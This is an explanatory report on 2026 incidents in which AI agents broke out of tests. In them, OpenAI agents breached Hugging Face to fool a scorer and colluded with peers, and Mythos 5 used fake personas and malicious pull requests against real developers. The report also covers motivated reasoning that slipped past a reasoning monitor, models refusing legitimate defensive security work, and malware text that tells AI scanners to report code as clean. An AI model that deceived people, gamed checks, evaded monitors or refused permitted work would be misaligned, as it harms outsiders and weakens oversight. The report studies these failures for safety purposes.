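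Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks contributed, but they conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first account of the incident that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. The independent investigators found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. The agents still worried that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

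OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. OpenAI also says in its August summary that most agents already had the right flag and gained nothing from their efforts.

The difference in motive affects which remedy would work. Giving the agents an acceptable way to report an impossible task might have done more than keeping the answers away from them. They already had the answers, so that would not have removed their reason to attack.

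Wijk and colleagues also found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents took risks that could only help others, such as sabotaging their own task to learn how the system responded.

A few agents refused to take part. Others objected only to particular steps. For example, one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the message social engineering. These objections rarely limited the attack. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did.

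These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the transcripts. They acknowledge that it made errors and could have misled them. OpenAI did not pay for the work but provided about $400,000 in free computing credits. It could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say they noted every removal important to their conclusions.

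### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls for each machine and for the wider cluster. A single compromised service should no longer give an agent internet access.

OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. Staff receive serious alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In July, OpenAI took more than ten times that long to begin stopping the tests. It is also working on a system that stops a test if nobody responds.

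To address the causes, OpenAI is training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It paused some training while it strengthened its security. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The clearest evidence of improvement is a later OpenAI test that included tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol often went after them, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that Astra is less likely to leave its task, although OpenAI designed the test and knew what had gone wrong in July. The result does not show whether the new sandbox would hold an agent that tried to escape.

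Researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI describes the July events as a rare combination of circumstances, but Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models attacked real systems during tests. That same month, models in a UK government test targeted real people.

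METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run OpenAI's research model, so they could not test whether the new safeguards would change its behavior.

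## The UK test in which models targeted real people

About two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models in one of its own tests were attacking real people and organisations. Nobody had asked them to, and the filters that normally block hacking were off. The incident is therefore evidence about how often models attempt harm unprompted, but it shows little about what the filters would have stopped.

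### How the test worked

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with one it already used. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents worked in virtual machines that kept them away from the institute's other systems. AISI gave them access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

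Each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag, according to OpenAI (2026). The instructions listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had not previously seen a clear need for such rules, because developers train their models to behave safely.

In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly banned the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that ten Mythos 5 runs contained this error, and that the model tried to use the banned network in seven of them. The table excludes those attempts and counts only actions against real people and organisations.

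| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. If the runs had been independent, a gap this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would appear by chance only about 2% of the time, but that figure doesn't strictly apply here. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the 21% is a rough guide to how often the model would take such actions in a new test.

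### The attack on a software project

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the challenge within the rules and failed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model then noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub. The model searched GitHub for a project whose software the machine might be downloading, and chose one whose developers had no connection with the test.

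Mythos 5 was attempting a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target will later install. If the developers had accepted its code, the project's ordinary users might have installed it too.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. The model hid its origin to get around GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account, and submitted a malicious pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). It also emailed the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and pretended to be a human user.

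An outside developer became suspicious, used an isolated environment to run other code that the model had uploaded, and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 responded by inventing a second person, who endorsed the change by email and in the public discussion. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum. It was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its token budget and the run ended.

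The attack failed because a maintainer refused the code and an outside developer had tested it safely. Anthropic's safeguards did not help stop it because AISI had switched them off. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people staying alert.

AISI's security team discovered the activity separately. On the morning of July 28, three days after the test began, a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had no monitor watching the agents as they worked, though one could have raised the alarm much earlier.

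### The other runs

Anthropic also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them the model tried to plant instructions for an AI system it expected to review its code. In one case the model published a fake payment page to distribute malware, and in another it tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. There is no confirmed case of it breaking into an outside system.

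The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were less serious. In one, it used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The code was meant for software inside the test range, the set-up did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. As OpenAI describes them, neither action involved deceiving a person.

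The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Incidents in other companies' tests

On July 30, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models attacked real systems during hacking tests. It later found a fourth. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic described the four incidents in September:

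- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
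- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. In most replays from the same transcript it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

These incidents did more damage than the UK one, although Mythos 5 used more deception against the GitHub developers. Anthropic said it had never before seen one of its models attempt this kind of social engineering on real people.

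OpenAI disclosed a similar case on August 4. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, had accidentally connected a test to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also describes incidents in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked another company during an outside test and a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

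The behaviour is probably not limited to one company's training, given so many cases within a few months. These cases cannot show how often it happens, because companies have not published comparable counts of the tests in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's final search covered about 481 million transcripts and found only its four known incidents, but most of those transcripts were not hacking tests with an open connection.

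### What would have blocked the attack

AISI did not repeat its 122 runs with the classifiers on, so the test cannot show how many of the 19 actions the classifiers would have blocked. No follow-up has made that comparison. In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations with the classifiers off to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI also kept the classifiers off for every model in their October investigation.

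According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says that Fable 5's production safeguards would have flagged the UK attack immediately. Anthropic also concluded that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three of its own main incidents, and that the classifiers that check an agent's actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Like OpenAI's replays of the Hugging Face break-in, these tests do not show what a persistent agent does after a block.

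A trial with the classifiers on would also need careful design. Fable 5's filter is meant to block even authorised penetration testing, so it would probably stop an agent during the permitted part of the exercise, long before the agent turned to GitHub. If no attacks occurred, that would show that the filter stops hacking work in general, but not whether it can distinguish an attack on a stranger from the assigned task.

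That distinction matters most to people with access to Mythos 5. AISI stresses that the models it tested are not on sale in the configurations it used, but members of Project Glasswing use Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers. They have to rely on the model's training, any other monitoring and their own sandboxes.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning are a less reliable substitute than the Hugging Face case suggested. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, but Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated. When Anthropic ran a new reasoning monitor on the PyPI incident, it raised no alarm because of this explanation, although it caught the other incidents it was tested on. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

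Restricting the internet connection would have been the surest protection. AISI has stopped giving agents internet access in such tests until it has stronger controls. It is also adding live monitoring and checking that each task has a permitted solution. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it may have missed.

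### Whether the model knew its targets were real

In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Mythos 5 had often called the people it attacked "personas", which suggested that it sincerely believed they were not real. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation that casts doubt on that explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues used compaction, in which a model whose working memory fills up during a long agent task writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. They took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real.

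The model resumed its task from the edited summary. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate trials, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. AISI counted either preparing or carrying out a further attack as continuing.

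The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in only three of 25 trials (12%). By contrast, facts implying that the attack was wrong had no visible effect on its behaviour. The difference supports AISI's view that missing instructions contributed to the incident, but the instruction failed too often to be a dependable safeguard.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five of the six other models in the main comparison (all except Claude Opus 5.5) also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

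A model's answer to a direct question does not prove that it had the same thought while attacking, because the question may prompt it to consider harm it would otherwise have ignored. In the trials where models attacked, between 11% and 57% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Many of the attacks therefore look more like carelessness than a decision to hurt someone.

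When Mythos 5 did give reasons for calling its target simulated, they were often poor. In 90% of its answers about the maintainer, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but human programmers who use Claude commonly keep such a file. In about a third of its answers, it argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

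Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect, because they have no access to Anthropic's training data.

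Anthropic had found something similar in the PyPI incident. It showed individual results, without the surrounding work, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the attack. This is good evidence that the model could interpret the results correctly when it had no task to finish.

### How hard the attack was to stop once it had begun

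Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same GitHub attack. Constantin quotes its conclusion that the episode was "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic restarted the transcript from different points, also without real internet access, and published how often the model attacked or stopped. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives the main results.

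| Where the replay started | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Added a thought that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | None | Stopped in 2% |
| During the attack | Added signs that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

Anthropic suggests that an attack builds momentum. This would also help explain AISI's results, since AISI restarted the model at a point where it had already planned the attack and was about to submit the code. However, AISI changed the facts in a summary, while Anthropic's most effective change was to the model's own earlier reasoning. A model may give more weight to a concern that appears to be its own.

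A warning in the middle of the attack barely helped, so a safeguard that acts on the model's reasoning should work best if it intervenes before the first harmful step.

The 83% figure is far above the 21% of runs in the original test because Anthropic started from the worst run, after the model had failed using permitted methods. It measures how reliably that situation led to an attack, not how often Mythos 5 attacks people in hacking exercises generally.

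### Rates across models

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether the behaviour would recur beyond a single transcript. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. The researchers recorded whether the model turned to an outside party, such as the maintainer of a public software project, and how far it went. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it stopped short of doing so.

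| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
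| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it saw no workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mainly objected to the attack itself. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because its long reasoning ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs.

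Astra's result is the most surprising. In OpenAI's own test with tempting targets, Astra never left its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. In AISI's exercises, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Astra may have detected that AISI's exercises were simulated and inferred that nobody could be hurt, since it wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. AISI still counts the attacks as unsanctioned because they were outside the task Astra had been given.

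How often a model makes harmful attempts can therefore depend as much on the test as on the model. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would have concluded that the problem was solved in Astra.

### Better training or awareness of the test

Every comparison has found that newer Claude models attack much less often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic and AISI both accept this. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested.

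Anthropic published further figures when it released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It had tested how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported that they did so in 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The table shows these rates alongside the earlier results.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Newer Claude models |
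|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September: severely harmful action in a task with no permitted solution | About 80% | About 30% (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) |
| Anthropic, October: began the GitHub attack in replays | 83% | 0–13% (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and a research model) |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, October: tried to deliver malicious code | 60% | 0–1% (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) |
| Anthropic, November: used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | 39% | 3.1–3.3% (Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |

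The newer models did better each time, but the size of the improvement varies widely. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of Anthropic's September trials and tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's. The October replays also had the newer models continue a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, and a model may be less likely to continue work unlike its own.

Anthropic has some direct evidence for the effect of training. When it added more exercises in safe behaviour to a model's reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its attempts, the model showed less biased reasoning on a separate test. Biased reasoning had also declined from one released model to the next. But Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, and less bias on a reasoning test does not guarantee fewer attacks.

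The evidence for test awareness comes from what the models write. In only 2% of runs in AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The newer Claude models did so far more often. AISI's researchers read Opus 5.5's transcripts from the replays and noticed that this suspicion generally led the model not to attack.

A model may attack more often than it would in real life if it believes its targets are simulated, because it sees no victim, but less often if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. The low rates for newer Claude models could therefore understate how often they would attack real people, while Astra's high rate could overstate it.

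For awareness of being tested to explain the whole drop in AISI's figures, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, it would have to prevent 99.5% of the attacks that the newer model would otherwise have made. The transcripts can't rule this out, because the model may suspect a test without writing it down, but it seems more likely that training accounts for part of the drop.

Awareness of being tested could explain much more of the result for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate test by AISI, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If it was equally suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox, never broke the rules when suspicious, and otherwise behaved exactly like Mythos 5, it would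 have used outside credentials or files in about 1.6% of scenarios (4% of 39%). That is lower than the 3.1% Anthropic observed.

The sandbox figures are consistent with training having sharply reduced the rate of attempts, and the drop can be explained without a classifier. The figures cannot show how much of the drop would remain if the model believed the setting was real. Researchers could learn more by comparing runs in which the same model does and does not suspect a test, but if it is suspicious 96% of the time, there are very few runs in which it does not.

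Bad behaviour in a simulation is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real, because the models in the UK and PyPI incidents said the same about real targets. Outside tests, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the internal work it examined.

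## When safeguards block defenders

In both July incidents, testers had switched off the filters on the models that attacked outsiders. But when Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the models' filters blocked much of the work. Hugging Face finished the investigation with a Chinese model that it ran on its own servers.

### Hugging Face's investigation

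The attack log recorded more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read all of it, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This required sending the models large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked those requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

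Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Her article includes no reply from Anthropic. Hugging Face said it was passing its experience on to the providers, and that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

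Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Running its own copy of the model also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals. Talos, which calls such refusals a "safety penalty" on defenders, wrote that they delayed the company's response but did not say by how much. Hugging Face does not claim in its disclosure that the attacker stayed in its systems longer as a result. The delay was probably modest for a company that already had the staff and hardware to run a large model. A smaller company might have had to read the log by hand.

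### How often defenders meet refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for securing a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and 18.9% for responding to an incident. The models refused no requests for log analysis, perhaps because the students' logs contained much less attack code than Hugging Face's.

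These figures are a poor guide to current products because the three models tested date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. The variation with wording is more useful than the rates themselves. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

Students' requests were refused more often when they claimed to have permission (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). This seems to contradict Talos's finding from criminals' logs, where claiming permission usually worked. The criminals used newer models and could argue with them over many messages, while each student request stood alone. The student result is also uncertain because the published rates imply that only about 100 to 150 requests mentioned permission, and people may mention it mostly when asking for something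 sensitive.

To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from the refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they reworded only the refused requests, the rate could not have risen, and a model might have accepted some of them on a second try even without the change.

Wording still affects whether more recent models refuse a request. In TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), Paul Giorgi of the threat-detection company ExtraHop describes asking AI agents to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw. Many models refused at first, but most of those completed the same investigation after his team reworded the request. One major model refused every version. A filter that reacts to wording slows down honest analysts, and a patient attacker can also reword a request.

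Some security companies now build products that automatically pass a refused request to another model. The Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs did this by hand, and it works for the same reason in both cases. Fifteen of these companies formed the Agentic SOC Alliance in July to promote designs with interchangeable models.

### Malware that provokes a refusal

Attackers have also begun to provoke refusals on purpose. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the research arm of the security company ESET, describes a malicious script from an attack on a target in Ukraine. The attackers had added a fake request for help with a weapon of mass destruction in a comment, which is text that a computer ignores when it runs the script. ESET believes they wanted an AI scanner to refuse and stop reading before it reached the malicious code.

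ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, Markovic (2026) adds that the group usually targets transport and energy organisations and has handed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

ESET does not name any scanner that the comment defeated, and it gives no success rate. The script is good evidence that attackers expect their targets to use AI for defence, but not that the trick works. Socket, another security company, found malicious packages on PyPI that also contained text designed to trigger safety rules.

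Two related tricks do not depend on safeguards, so removing a model's refusals would not stop them. One package in the same campaign contained an instruction to report the code as clean. A package on a different service repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the limited amount of text a model can read at once.

Malware that provokes a refusal gets through if the scanner treats a missing answer as a clean result. If the scanner instead holds every refused file for a person to examine, that person can recognize the attack from the comment that provoked the refusal, because ordinary scripts do not contain requests for help with weapons.

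Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Markovic that companies should combine AI analysis with older methods, such as running a suspicious file in a sandbox and watching its behaviour. He considers some of these methods cheaper and more reliable. ESET sells such products, but his advice follows from how the trick works, since a comment doesn't affect what a program does when it runs. Google advises security teams to treat the code they review as untrusted input and to filter out planted instructions before they reach an agent.

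A refusal can also help a defender. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes how a model's guardrails can point to a vulnerability. If a company asks a model to review 200 of its own files and the model refuses to discuss three of them, those three may be the best place to start looking for flaws. With open-source software, an attacker could run the same review and get the same hint. The hint is much less useful if the guardrails often block harmless code.

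### Why false positives are hard to avoid

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is harmful.

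In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of those that the filter catches and f is its false positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

For half of the blocks to be correct in this example, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,500.

The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If security staff send 20,000 of the million requests and receive half of the wrongful blocks, the safeguards wrongly block about 5,000 of their requests, or 25%, compared with about 0.5% of everyone else's.

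Suppose the provider instead chose a narrower filter that catches only 60% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks just 0.05% of harmless ones. It would wrongly block 9,499 fewer harmless requests than the broad filter but let 35 more harmful ones through. The broad filter is then the better choice only if a missed harmful request does more than about 271 times as much damage as a wrongful block. That is easy to believe when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but much harder when it is for help with a routine website scan.

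*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers rate each kind of request by how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how much it helps defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it and how technically complex it is. Such ratings could make a policy more consistent, but they would not reveal who sent a request. The same request to scan private code for flaws may come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it.

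### The rewritten biology filter

Fable 5 went on sale in June with a very wide safety margin in biology, so its classifier blocked almost every question on the subject. On August 7, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model in the company's tests.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier to match. Fable 5 should now answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work.

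The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, not only mistaken ones. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the company gives no catch rate for either version. Given how broad the first filter was, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were probably harmless, but we don't know how many harmful ones now get through too.

The revision did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional research and drug development. Better rules cannot easily solve that problem, because legitimate and dangerous work can be the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine also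 requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

For such work, Anthropic has opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to its models with looser biology safeguards.

### Access for vetted defenders

Vetting lets a provider loosen its filters for the people they hinder most. In the invented example, suppose the provider vets the security staff who send 20,000 requests, and only two of those requests are harmful. Turning the filter off for this group would let through about 5,000 more harmless requests and at most two more harmful ones. That is roughly 2,500 harmless requests for each harmful one, compared with 271 when the provider loosened the filter for everyone.

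After the break-in, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said at the time that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the filters. But OpenAI already had a programme for vetted security researchers, so part of the problem was that Hugging Face had not joined before it needed help.

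Anthropic expanded its equivalent in October, replacing one level of access with three. The details in the table come from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
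| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The lowest level covers the work that Hugging Face could not get done in July. It also includes recent Mythos models, which Anthropic had previously limited to a small group of partners. But two days is a long time during an attack, and OpenAI's agents spread through several groups of Hugging Face's servers within 13 hours. A company therefore has to enrol before an emergency, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block some permitted work even after enrolment.

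Some of the conditions limit the use of stolen API keys, which the French-speaking hacker relied on. Organisations in the programme must now replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief has less time to use a stolen one. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense access.

Users also have to let Anthropic keep records of their work to look for misuse, although some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this. This would trouble a company in the position of Hugging Face, which was glad to keep the attacker's data and its own credentials to itself. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the records in cloud systems they control.

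Anthropic's guide gives no figures for how many applicants are approved, how many blocks approved users avoid, or how often they misuse their access. The benefit of vetting is therefore supported only by a plausible argument. For the revised biology filter, there is at least a measured reduction in fallbacks.

### Who does not qualify

Anyone can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, repair known flaws, look for flaws in their own software and sort security alerts. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt other security work by people outside the vetting programme, including malware analysis and tests of whether an exploit works.

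The access rules disadvantage independent experts the most. An individual can get Defense access with a paid account and a government identity document, but cannot apply for Red Team access, which covers penetration testing, however skilled they are. The honest bug hunter in the Talos logs could therefore get help to confirm a flaw but not to develop an exploit for it. A small testing firm with no accreditation, industry membership or recent credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of past work. Red Team access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices, which a large firm is more likely to have already.

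A company approved to use the model for its own security needs separate permission for each service it offers customers. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers send their own requests to the model. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level of access together with the US government, which may make a foreign power company uncomfortable.

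Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. In the meantime they can use an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, if they can afford the hardware and their employer allows it. Criminals can also use open-weight models, and they don't need an employer's permission.

### The dispute over broad filters

Anthropic argues that its broad biology filter let most customers have Fable 5 sooner. Waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for all users, including the many who never ask about biology. Anthropic also believes that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a weapon help that is unavailable elsewhere. People who disguise such work as ordinary research would find it easiest to get past a narrow filter.

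Critics reply that the filters hinder defenders without restricting attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform readily. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, whose business depends on open models, went further than his company's disclosure. He called closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack because they may refuse to examine the evidence or flag the defender's account. The developer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, has less at stake and fears that the limits make software less safe overall. Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the incident and passed the job to a weaker model.

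Sacks's argument is persuasive only for tasks that freely available models do well. GLM-5.2 could read the attack log, so blocking the same work on Claude withheld little from attackers and delayed a defender. But Mythos 5 is far better at building exploits than Opus 4.8, which Forlini reports was roughly GLM-5.2's equal when it came out. If that comparison holds for hacking, a filter on exploit development withheld help that an attacker could not have got from GLM-5.2.

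Defensive and criminal uses are hard to separate in practice. An analyst who asks how a piece of attack code works may need the same explanation as a criminal who wants to repair it. A provider could allow the explanation and block the repair, but it would have to recognise when a conversation moved from one to the other. It would also have to adjust what it allowed and blocked as open-weight models improved.
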